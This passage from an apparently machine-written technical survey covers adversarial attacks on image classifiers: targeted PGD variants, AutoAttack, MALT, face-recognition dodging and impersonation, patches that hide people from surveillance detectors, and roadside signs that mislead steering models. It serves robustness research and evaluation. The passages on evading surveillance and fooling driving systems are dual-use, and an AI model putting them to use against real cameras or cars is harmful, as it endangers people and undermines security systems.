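The example classifier shows one reason. With a budget of 0.2, an untargeted PGD search gets stuck in the corner near C from about 22% of random starts, so two such runs would both fail about 5% of the time. If the evaluator instead aims one run at B and the other at C, the run at C always fails but the run at B always succeeds, and one error is enough.

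A fixed target can also restore a vanished gradient. When the classifier's logits are multiplied by 1,000, the untargeted gradient is zero at the clean input, but the loss for target B still has slopes of 3,000 and −4,000. This works only if the program computes the loss from the logits. If it first rounds the probabilities to zero, the targeted gradient can vanish too, as it did when Carlini and Wagner tried L-BFGS on distilled networks.

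Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every incorrect class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

### MultiTargeted: a new target at every restart

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart of PGD takes a new wrong class t and maximises

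zₜ − z_y

where z stands for the logits. The loss ignores all the other classes. Once t outscores y, the model has made an error even if a third class scores higher than both.

In a linear model, the difference between the target class's score and the true class's score is linear in the input, so a gradient search within an ordinary norm budget can't get stuck below the maximum difference. The usual untargeted loss uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it can have several peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted, with at least one restart per wrong class, always finds the worst perturbation for a linear model.

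They also ran a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the trials where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Few wrong classes are within reach on a robust model, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss errors on the models that appear most robust.

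The gains on real networks were smaller. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained to resist PGD, ordinary PGD with 180 restarts reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted, with 20 restarts for each of nine targets, reduced it to 44.05%. On a network trained with another defence, TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD for each model but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, so the comparison didn't favour their own method.

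On handwritten digits, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering the network's accuracy to 88.21%, against 88.43% for the attack that tried each target. Gowal and colleagues found that this network was far from linear around its inputs, so many restarts with one loss were more useful than a few restarts for each target.

On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers appeared more robust than a standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The network's developers had reported an advantage against attacks with randomly chosen targets. Gowal and colleagues point out that both findings can be true, since a network can be harder to push towards a random class but just as easy to push towards at least one wrong class.

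An evaluator can also vary the loss instead of the target. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found no single loss reliable enough. Switching from cross-entropy to a logit-based loss during a PGD run made the attack stronger than using either loss throughout.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made targeting a routine part of testing with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

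| Part | Aim | Method | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | untargeted | highest loss within the budget | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | nine wrong classes in turn | highest loss within the budget | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | nine wrong classes in turn | smallest perturbation | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | untargeted | random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

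FAB is a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary as linear, much as DeepFool does. Croce and Hein included Square Attack, a black-box method, because it still works when gradients are useless. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The targeted version of the DLR loss, which the search maximises, is

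−(z_y − zₜ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The ordinary DLR loss divides by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎. If t were the third-highest class, that division would always give −1 while the model was still correct, and the search would have no slope to follow. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but means that the loss needs at least four classes, so it can't run on the two-input example.

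Croce and Hein justified the targeted versions by comparing them with untargeted ones on the same defended models. On colour images, robust accuracy was lower under targeted APGD on 35 of 36 models, and under targeted FAB on 29 of 32. The largest difference was 12.5 percentage points, on a CIFAR-10 model with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attacks had nine runs each and the untargeted ones five, so extra computation may explain some of the advantage. On handwritten digits, the untargeted versions usually did better, as in the tests by Gowal and colleagues.

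Targeting also reduces the computation FAB needs. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's score at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between y and t, so the computation per target doesn't grow with the number of classes.

Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four parts. Used alone, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 45 of 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse.

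Almost all of that 89-point drop came from changing the loss rather than adding targets. The model kept 89.48% accuracy under untargeted cross-entropy and 0% under targeted DLR, but *untargeted* DLR alone reduced it to 0.49%.

### MALT: choosing better targets

AutoAttack targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, and a class with a high logit isn't necessarily close. At the point (0.4, 0.4) in the example classifier, the logits of A, B and C are 0, −1.1 and −2.2. B scores higher than C, but its logit also changes more slowly. The ℓ2 distance is 1.1/5 = 0.22 for B and 2.2/13 = 0.17 for C, so C is the easier target. The ℓ∞ distances are 0.157 and 0.129. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.14, an evaluator who targeted only B would miss the misclassification as C.

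*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks targets by this estimated distance. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and divides each one's logit gap to the predicted class by the size of the difference between the two classes' gradients. It then runs targeted APGD on the nine classes with the smallest results. The ranking is exact for a linear model under ℓ2, but only an estimate for deep networks under ℓ∞ budgets, which the paper also tests.

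In two ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by aiming at the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Such cases were rare, and across nine defended models MALT lowered the measured robust accuracy by only 0 to 0.07 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. The test sets had 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and 5,000 ImageNet images, so AutoAttack's simple choice of targets missed at most seven images per model.

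The saving in time was much larger. MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. In the worst case it needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. MALT is faster because it leaves out the three attacks that AutoAttack runs besides targeted APGD, including Square Attack with its 5,000 queries. Better targets don't directly produce the saving, since AutoAttack's targeted APGD takes only 1,800 passes.

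Leaving out Square Attack is risky on models with misleading gradients. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 32.34% accuracy under targeted APGD but only 20.44% under Square Attack. Melamed and colleagues tested models from the top of a public leaderboard, and their results don't show how MALT would perform on a model like that CIFAR-10 one.

### AutoAttack in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Melamed and colleagues used, ranks models by their accuracy against AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) already counted more than 120 defended models there.

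In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues criticised this practice because AutoAttack measures robustness at one budget, and the ranking can change at another. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places. They also objected that AutoAttack doesn't show how many adversarial examples it has missed, and that its amount of computation is fixed, so a user can't choose a less demanding or more thorough version.

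As an alternative, Scionis and colleagues built combinations of minimum-norm attacks for a chosen number of passes. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on all 13 test models in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. These scores cover a range of perturbation budgets. AutoAttack covers only one budget per run, so they had to estimate its curve from about ten runs.

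Their pool included targeted runs at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with any error counted as a success. A selection procedure divided the passes among untargeted runs, random restarts and targeted runs according to how much each improved the result. With 4,000 passes, it selected no targeted runs in any norm. With 12,000, it gave them about 40% of the passes in ℓ0 and ℓ2, but under 1% in ℓ∞ and none in ℓ1, because restarts improved the result more in those two norms.

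Croce and Hein, whose ℓ∞ results seem to conflict with this, measured something different. They wanted the lowest accuracy at a single budget, where a few hard-to-attack images matter, while Scionis and colleagues wanted small perturbations on average across all images.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimal test, and some new defences need further testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's final layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Part of this calculation jumps abruptly, which makes the gradients unreliable, so Wang also computed attacks on two smoother substitutes, one of which was the original final layer. An early version of the defence had seemed robust only because its gradients were misleading, and attacks computed on the original layer could exploit it.

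### Dodging and impersonation

Face recognition research calls the attacker's aims dodging and impersonation. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), attackers use dodging to escape surveillance and impersonation to pass an authentication check. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) calls dodging analogous to an untargeted attack and impersonation analogous to a targeted one.

The analogy holds for a network that picks one name from a fixed list, as in Sharif's eyeglass experiments. Impersonation is also harder than dodging in this case, as the general argument predicts. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a later experiment with printed glasses designed by a trained generator. On average, the network identified the wearer as the chosen person in 67.58% of video frames, a lower success rate than for dodging.

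Definitions of dodging differ. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes it as making the system identify the attacker as an arbitrary other person, while the 2022 survey also counts going undetected. The difference matters for a fugitive, because a match with another wanted person would still bring the police.

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) measured how often a camera system recognised people on a blacklist. The system identified them in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with makeup designed to fool it. This was a black-box test, but a white-box test could use the same definition of success. The random makeup is a useful control because it accounts for about 14 points of the 46-point drop in recognition.

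A face verification system compares two faces and answers "match" or "no match". With only two possible answers, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, so that distinction can't separate impersonation from dodging. They differ in their starting point, because dodging turns a match into a non-match and impersonation turns a non-match into a match.

An attacker can also want to impersonate a victim and dodge recognition at the same time. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes a face image that must match the victim and must not match the attacker. Both conditions are needed because a verification system compares the image with each stored face separately, so the image could match both people. A classifier gives only one name, so impersonation automatically includes dodging.

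The same paper describes attackers who would accept a match with any of several people. Someone who wants to enter an office, for example, could pass as any employee with access. This aim lies between targeted and untargeted. As in MultiTargeted, the attacker can aim at each acceptable person in turn and stop at the first success.

### Hiding a person from a detector

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. To hide a person, the attacker has to push the score of every box around that person below the threshold. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues trained patches to do this. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that printed copies hid people from the YOLO detector.

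Neither of the two standard losses fits this aim well. The attack looks untargeted because the attacker has no wrong class to use as t. But a detector that relabels the person as a dog has made an error and still reports an object. If the detector must report nothing, hiding is closer to a targeted attack whose target is "nothing". Relabelling is enough, though, if an alarm reacts only to boxes labelled "person".

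Success rates depend on which errors the researchers count. REAP counted both missed and mislabelled road signs, whereas the tests of sign-hiding attacks on production cars counted only signs that the car failed to display in time.

A detector also gives many answers for one image, so an attacker can aim at one object or at all of them. The 2023 survey describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object, even though the patch doesn't overlap any of them. An attacker who wants to hide only one person has to leave the other boxes intact, and the loss for a single label can't include that condition.

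## Which combinations of the three axes are common, and which are rare?

Most published white-box attacks are digital and optimise each perturbation separately, and untargeted and targeted versions are about equally common. Attacks that train a generator are much rarer, and physical attacks that do so are the rarest. Every combination has at least one published example.

### The eight combinations

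Five of the examples in the table are new. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (2018) presents A3GN, which alters a photograph of a face so that a recognition network matches it to a different person. Kurakin and colleagues describe a competition entry that trained a network to output perturbations that raise the loss on the true class. DPatch is a patch attack on object detectors, and *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* reports tests of it on printed stickers. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) trains generators to design eyeglass frames, and *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) trains one to design roadside signs.

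A dagger marks a method that can run with either aim, and so also belongs in the matching row for the other aim.

| Delivery and method | Aim | Examples | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, optimisation-based | untargeted | PGD†, DeepFool | a new search for each input, with any wrong class accepted |
| Digital, optimisation-based | targeted | Szegedy's L-BFGS attack, C&W† | a new search for each input, towards a chosen class |
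| Digital, learning-based | untargeted | competition network, Poursaeed's generator† | training pushes outputs away from the true class |
| Digital, learning-based | targeted | Adversarial Transformation Networks†, A3GN | training pushes outputs towards a chosen class or person |
| Physical, optimisation-based | untargeted | 2016 eyeglass frames†, DPatch stickers | printed patterns from a search, with no required wrong answer |
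| Physical, optimisation-based | targeted | 3D-printed turtle, road-sign stickers | a search over many views, towards "rifle" or a speed limit |
| Physical, learning-based | untargeted | Adversarial Generative Nets†, PhysGAN | printed output of a trained generator, with any error accepted |
| Physical, learning-based | targeted | Adversarial Generative Nets† | the same kind of generator, trained to impersonate one person |

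### What the surveys count

The catalogue by Serban and colleagues lists the aims of 24 white-box attacks. If every attack without a generator counts as optimisation-based, they divide as follows:

| Method | Untargeted only | Targeted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Learning-based | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two aims are about equally common among the optimisation attacks. All four generators can produce targeted attacks, and *AI-GAN* (2020), a later generator, also concentrates on targeted attacks because they are harder. But four examples are too few to show that generators suit targeted attacks better, and the catalogue omits the untargeted network from the competition.

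The catalogue has no column for digital or physical delivery. Serban and colleagues cover only object recognition and say they do not treat physical experiments in detail. Wei and colleagues counted just four papers on physical attacks or defences among that survey's references.

Wei and colleagues' 2025 survey, by contrast, excludes purely digital work. Its tables of attacks on face recognition, driving and surveillance contain 57 entries (one attack appears twice), 36 of them with white-box access. Each survey leaves out most of what the other covers, so their totals can't give a ratio of digital to physical attacks.

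The 2025 tables also have no columns for aim or for the use of a generator, but their descriptions of the patches give a rough idea of how many attacks used one. Wei and colleagues say that GANs produced most of the patches that depict something recognisable, and only 8 of the 36 white-box entries are patches of this kind. At least one of the eight used style transfer instead of a GAN. Some attacks that use a GAN, such as AdvWT, are also optimisation-based.

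Adversarial Generative Nets and PhysGAN are both white-box during training. For Adversarial Generative Nets, Sharif's group assumed full knowledge of the face network's architecture and parameters. For PhysGAN, Kong's group trained their generator with gradients from the steering model. The survey by Wei and colleagues labels the first attack black-box and discusses the second among transfer attacks, so its headings show no white-box physical generators. Sharif's group did test transfer to other networks, but it was not a goal of the attack.

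### Adversarial Generative Nets: eyeglasses from a trained generator

Adversarial Generative Nets (AGNs) use a generator and a discriminator, as AdvGAN does, but their generator takes 25 random numbers as input instead of the image under attack. It outputs a pattern for an eyeglass frame, and changing the numbers lets one generator produce many designs for the same wearer.

Sharif and colleagues wanted designs that looked like ordinary glasses but had been unable to express that requirement as a formula, so they collected examples. They gathered 26,520 images from web searches and kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. They copied the colours and textures onto one fixed frame shape and replaced any colour their printer couldn't reproduce with the nearest one it could.

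The generator and discriminator first trained on these designs alone, until the generator's output looked realistic. The attack training then alternated between updating the discriminator and the generator. To update the generator, the program placed new designs on photographs of the wearer and computed two gradients, one from the discriminator and one from the face network. It scaled the longer gradient down to the length of the shorter one, then weighted the discriminator's gradient at 25% and the face network's at 75%. Training stopped when the face network was fooled, or after one pass through the data.

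The attack score, which the generator tries to raise, depends on the aim:

dodging:  (sum of the probabilities of all wrong people) − p(wearer)

impersonation:  p(target) − (sum of the probabilities of everyone else)

Since the probabilities add up to one, these equal 1 − 2p(wearer) and 2p(target) − 1. In the two-input example at (0.5, 0.5), where A has a probability of 72% and C has 1.5%, the score is −0.44 for an untargeted attack and −0.97 for an attack aimed at C.

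*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), a revised version of the paper, gives the fullest account of the trials. Three of the researchers each tried to dodge recognition and to impersonate someone on four face networks, two of which recognised 10 people and two 143. For each attack, they trained a generator on 45 photographs of the wearer in different poses, sampled 48 designs and printed the one that worked best digitally. The wearer then moved their head while a camera recorded about 75 video frames per attack. A second set of trials varied the lighting instead of the pose.

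The researchers compared AGNs with their own 2016 attack, which searches directly for the frame's colours:

| Test | AGN, dodging | AGN, impersonation | 2016 attack, dodging | 2016 attack, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 100% | 88% to 100% | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| Printed, varied pose | 97% | 68% | 67% | 31% |
| Printed, varied light | 96% | 61% | not compared | not compared |

The digital figures are the share of attacks that succeeded on each network, and the printed figures are the average share of video frames on which the attack succeeded. In the digital test, where the search ignored printability, the generator had no clear advantage over it. In print, the generator did much better than the search at both targeted and untargeted attacks.

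The 68% overstates how reliably a wearer could impersonate a person chosen in advance. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random, so the 12 reported results took 22 attempts. Across those 12, the share of frames in which the impersonation succeeded ranged from 3% to 100%. If the system also required high confidence before accepting a match, the average would fall to 37%. The comparison with the 2016 attack also favours AGNs, because the 2016 attack was tested on the targets that the researchers kept after trying AGNs.

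The original paper describes keeping the 12 best designs for each attack, then choosing designs by hand to print and test until one worked. The revised paper describes printing only the best design, but 21 of the 24 success rates are the same in both versions, so it is unclear how often the first printed design would have worked.

These trials used a separate generator for each combination of wearer, network and aim, and each generator supplied one printed design. Used this way, an AGN works much like an optimisation attack, with the generator's weights as the variables. The universal version fits the learning-based category better. Sharif and colleagues trained generators on 100 people and selected ten designs from them. At least one of the ten designs prevented recognition for 92% of the remaining people on one large network and 94% on the other. This test was digital and covered only dodging.

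### PhysGAN: one sign for a whole drive

PhysGAN attacks systems that output a steering angle instead of a class. The attack is untargeted because it seeks the largest possible steering error in either direction. Kong and colleagues wanted to replace a roadside advertisement with a nearly identical one that would mislead the model throughout the car's approach.

Their generator reads features from a 20-frame video clip and outputs one sign. The training program pastes this sign into every frame, adjusted for perspective, and computes the steering error over the whole clip. The attack loss is

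β · exp(−d/β)

where d measures the difference between the steering outputs for the original and altered clips, and β controls how quickly further increases in d stop mattering. A discriminator keeps the new sign close to the original.

In digital tests on three steering models and seven scenes, PhysGAN caused larger average errors than FGSM in all 21 model-scene combinations when FGSM could change only the roadside sign. When FGSM could change the whole frame, including the sky, it caused larger average errors than PhysGAN in all 21.

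For the physical tests, the researchers drove past printed signs at 20 mph and ran the models on the recordings. The typical steering error was 9 to 10 degrees with PhysGAN's sign, 5 to 6 with a version of Eykholt's road-sign attack, and under 2 with the original sign. In one test, an altered Apple Watch advertisement caused an error of 0.2 degrees in the first frame and 13.4 in the last, when the advertisement filled more of the picture. An altered McDonald's sign pushed the steering the other way, by up to 19.2 degrees.

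These comparisons don't show that a generator is better than a search. PhysGAN was trained on whole clips, whereas FGSM took a single step based on the middle frame, and Kong and colleagues describe the road-sign attack as optimised for a single scene. A fairer comparison would have been with a search for one sign that works across the same frames, as in expectation over transformation. Kong and colleagues also report that PhysGAN's sign led a car onto the kerb after 10 seconds, but a human driver was steering the car at 5 mph to imitate the model's errors.

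### Generators in 2025

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses a trained generator to make patches for the edges of traffic signs, where the patches don't cover the important parts. It drops the discriminator because training two competing networks is unstable, especially when the patch's position and shape are fixed. Instead, the generator's loss controls the patch's colour, texture and frequency content.

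*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) also trains a generator, which makes patches that resemble a chosen starting picture and make the target model predict a chosen class. It is similar to the targeted attacks in the table but is not white-box, because it uses a substitute model and is intended for black-box attacks.

### How printing weakens the case for a generator

A digital generator can quickly produce a different perturbation for each input, but a printed pattern has to stay the same for every frame. Like a universal perturbation, the printed pattern therefore usually needs a larger perturbation budget.

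Printing also takes far longer than running a generator, so saving a fraction of a second on computation hardly matters. If the attacker needs only one pattern, training a generator may take more work than searching for the pattern directly. This probably helps explain why physical generators are rare, but it is an inference from how the attacks work, since none of these studies tested why researchers chose one method over the other.

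A generator could be more useful to someone who needs many patterns, such as a defender who wants thousands of different patches. *IPG* (2025), which presents a method for training models to resist patches, notes that producing even one effective patch takes considerable time. Sharif and colleagues suggest using AGNs to produce training examples.

Appearance is a better reason to use a generator for a single printed object. Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people to judge whether frame patterns were real designs or the output of an algorithm. Participants judged 45% of the AGN patterns from the physical trials to be real, compared with 34% of those from the 2016 attack and 61% of the real designs.

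Some physical attacks can change their pattern. Wei and colleagues note that printed patches are hard to update but light is easier to adapt, and they describe an attack that projects patterns onto faces in real time. A fast generator would be more useful for this kind of attack than for one with a fixed pattern. A printed patch can also have more than one effect. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a fixed patch whose effect changes in response to predefined triggers, so it isn't always active.

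### Why printed attacks lose their targets

Small changes in a camera image can turn one wrong answer into another. The two-input classifier labels (0, 0.37) as C, but if the camera brightens x₂ by 0.02, the label becomes B. An attack aimed at C then fails, but an untargeted attack still succeeds because B is also wrong.

A physical attack can miss its target class and still cause an error. This happened in 16% of the photographs of the 3D-printed turtle and 31% of those of the 3D-printed baseball.

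Printing and photography may widen the gap between the two aims, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the AGN trials, the average gap between dodging and impersonation grew from about 5 percentage points digitally to 29 in print. For the 2016 attack, it grew from about 4 to 36. The digital test's stricter definition of success is unlikely to explain the change, because it should have made impersonation look harder digitally. But the digital and printed tests involved different people, and the printed tests had only three wearers.

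Sharif and colleagues attribute most of the failed impersonations to patterns with many nearly black or white pixels, which the printer couldn't reproduce. In their statistical analysis, the odds of fooling the network were about a third as high for the least printable colours as for the most printable ones, with other factors held equal. They did not test whether poor printability hurts impersonation more than dodging, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

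## What makes two attacks behave alike?

Two attacks can be alike in their algorithm, in the perturbations they produce, or in which defence stops them. Attacks that are alike in one of these ways often differ in another, and the three axes predict all of these similarities poorly. It usually helps more to know the norm, whether the attack fills a fixed budget or looks for the smallest perturbation, and whether many inputs share one perturbation.

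### Lines of descent

Many white-box attacks are small modifications of FGSM. *Protego* (2025) traces one line of attacks from FGSM through the basic iterative method to PGD. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) explains that PGD starts at a random point because a search that always starts at the clean input needs many steps and may still end close to where it began. A momentum version mixes earlier gradients into each step, which steadies the direction and helps the search leave poor local maxima. Auto-PGD and APGDmin continue this line.

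None of these changes moves the attack along any of the three axes. Other changes, some of them just as small, do:

| Starting point | Change | Result | Axis that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | use the target's label and reverse the step | targeted PGD | aim |
| PGD | average the loss over simulated views | an EOT attack | digital to physical |
| C&W | use its loss to train a generator | AdvGAN | optimisation to learning |
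| DeepFool | accumulate its steps over many images | a universal perturbation | none of the three fits well |
| APGD | adapt the budget during the search | APGDmin | none |

An EOT attack doesn't need a new search procedure, because the attacker can average the loss and keep PGD's update or an optimiser such as Adam. In the random-capture example, averaging over the possible captures doesn't change the sign of either slope along the search path, so with a budget of 0.2, PGD and its EOT version take the same steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7). If the simulated views include rotation or blur, the two perturbations can look quite different, although the algorithm is the same.

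Two attacks can also fall in the same category but use different algorithms. PGD and DeepFool can both be digital, optimisation-based and untargeted, but PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. DeepFool is closely related to FAB, which is the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, and to the original method for making universal perturbations.

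### When different attacks find the same perturbation

The two-input classifier shows that an attack's aim can matter very little. The table lists the perturbations that several digital, optimisation-based attacks find for the clean input (0.5, 0.5), where the answer is A. The PGD runs start at that input and have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

| Attack | Aim | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | untargeted | (−0.2, +0.2) |
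| PGD | class B | (−0.2, +0.2) |
| PGD | class C | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| DeepFool | untargeted | (−0.12, +0.16) |
| C&W, ℓ2 | class B | (−0.12, +0.16) |

Untargeted PGD and PGD targeted at B take identical steps because the untargeted search already moves toward B. The two targeted PGD runs are in the same cell of the classification, but they change x₂ in opposite directions. DeepFool and C&W differ in aim and algorithm but reach the same point because both search for the shortest ℓ2 path to the same border.

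Such exact matches are unlikely in deep networks because their boundaries are curved. The example still suggests that attacks should be hard to tell apart when they minimise the perturbation in the same norm and reach the same wrong class.

### Naming the attack behind an adversarial example

Researchers have tested how similarly attacks behave by training classifiers to identify which attack produced an image. If two attacks produce similar perturbations, the classifier should confuse them. The practical motive is attribution, since knowing an attacker's tools could help identify the attacker.

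Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used five attacks: FGSM, PGD in ℓ∞, PGD in ℓ2, the black-box Square Attack and a universal patch. They ran the first four at four budgets each and treated every combination of attack and budget as a separate class, for a total of 17. A network given the exact perturbation identified the correct class 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When only the altered image was available, accuracy averaged 54.8% and varied widely between training runs.

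A defender normally has only the altered image, so Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the perturbation. They compressed the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and subtracted the result from the uncompressed version. A network trained on these differences was right 85.1% of the time.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, instead trained a network to reconstruct the clean image. They used PGD, DeepFool, two versions of C&W and a small patch, with clean images as a sixth class. Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, also trained a network to extract the perturbation. They used the largest set of attacks, with eight white-box and five black-box methods.

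| Study | Classes | Altered image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 | 73.2% | 80.1% | not tested |

The high figures in the last column show that different algorithms usually leave different marks, even when they attack the same network within the same budget. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the attacks and numbers of classes differ. Four of the black-box methods that Ambati and colleagues included, such as blur and random noise, were very easy to recognise. If the classifier named those four correctly every time, its accuracy on the other nine was about 71%.

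### Which attacks do classifiers confuse?

In the tests by Ambati and colleagues, most of the confusion was between DeepFool, C&W and NewtonFool, a related white-box attack. They attribute this to the very small perturbations that all three tailor to each image. The black-box Boundary Attack overlapped with other attacks more than any other method. Like those three, it tries to minimise the perturbation, which it does by moving along the decision boundary. Working without gradients apparently didn't make its perturbations distinctive.

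Grouping the 13 attacks into gradient-based, decision-based and universal families raised accuracy only from 80.1% to 84.7%. The gain should have been much larger if attacks resembled only members of their own family.

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a classifier could tell FGSM, DeepFool and C&W apart using only the altered images. With all three attacks in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the victim network, compared with 33% for guessing. It recognised FGSM in at least 97% of cases, but C&W in only 30% to 62% and DeepFool in 48% to 83%. This fits the idea that minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and C&W, resemble one another.

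The results on handwritten digits don't fit it as well. There the classifier recognised C&W at least 91% of the time, but FGSM only 44% to 63% of the time. The hardest attack to recognise also changed with the data in the tests by Souri and colleagues. With the true perturbations, it was the ℓ∞ version of C&W on CIFAR-10, at 71.6%, and DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, at 64.0%.

The norm also makes a detectable difference, though not always a large one. Dotter and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of one attack apart, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were right 70% to 90% of the time for FGSM but only 60% for DeepFool. On digits, they were right at least 99% of the time for both attacks.

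*ReLATE+* (2025), a defence for time-series classifiers, uses a grouping that matches much of this evidence. When it detects an attack, it classifies the input into one of two groups to help choose a suitable model. One group contains FGSM, the basic iterative method, its momentum version and Auto-PGD. The other contains DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and ElasticNet. *ReLATE+* calls the first group "iteration-based", although FGSM takes only one step. "Fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm" would be better names for the two groups.

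### Size, victim and wrong answer

These classifiers may partly recognise the size of a perturbation instead of the algorithm. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) ran targeted FGSM and PGD against two victim networks, with several step sizes and numbers of steps. One of their methods counted how often each pair of brightness values occurred side by side. It rarely confused FGSM with PGD, but it often confused the two victim networks, attributing 74.6% of the weakest FGSM images made for VGG16 to the same attack on ResNet-50.

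In this test, FGSM changed each pixel by one or three brightness levels. Even the shortest PGD run took eight steps, so it could move a pixel by up to eight levels unless the clipping stopped it earlier. A classifier could tell the two attacks apart by that difference alone.

Other researchers tried to rule out perturbation size as an explanation. Dotter and colleagues grouped their images by the amount of change, but the groups were too unbalanced to support a conclusion. Nicholson and Emanuele compared two measures of image quality and saw no obvious clusters by attack, which makes size a less likely explanation for their results. Small perturbations were still harder to identify. When they added four more ℓ2 PGD budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, the accuracy of the JPEG method fell from 85.1% to 72.1%. Since every budget was a separate class, some of the errors probably came from confusing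 two runs of the same algorithm.

Attacks with recognisably different perturbations can still cause the same errors. Nicholson and Emanuele found that untargeted PGD and Square Attack in ℓ∞ produced very similar distributions of wrong labels. Under both attacks, the model most often gave photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, the same wrong label. The model's decision boundaries therefore seem to determine the error more than the attack does.

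Souri and colleagues also measured how strongly the victim model's loss on adversarial images depended on each filter (a group of weights that responds to one kind of pattern), relative to its usual level. PGD and the ℓ2 version of C&W mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool affected earlier ones, and the ℓ∞ version of C&W affected nearly all layers. By this measure, C&W in ℓ2 was more like PGD than like C&W in ℓ∞, although the strength of the effect differed. The norm may not be the only reason the two versions of C&W differed, because the ℓ2 version ran for 1,000 steps and the ℓ∞ version for 100.

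### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

A model can resist attacks measured in one norm but not another. Suppose two linear classifiers read a 784-pixel image of a digit, and in both the correct class leads by 1. The first relies on a single pixel, and changing that pixel by one unit can cut the lead by 5. The second relies equally on all 784 pixels, and changing any one of them by one unit can cut the lead by 0.05.

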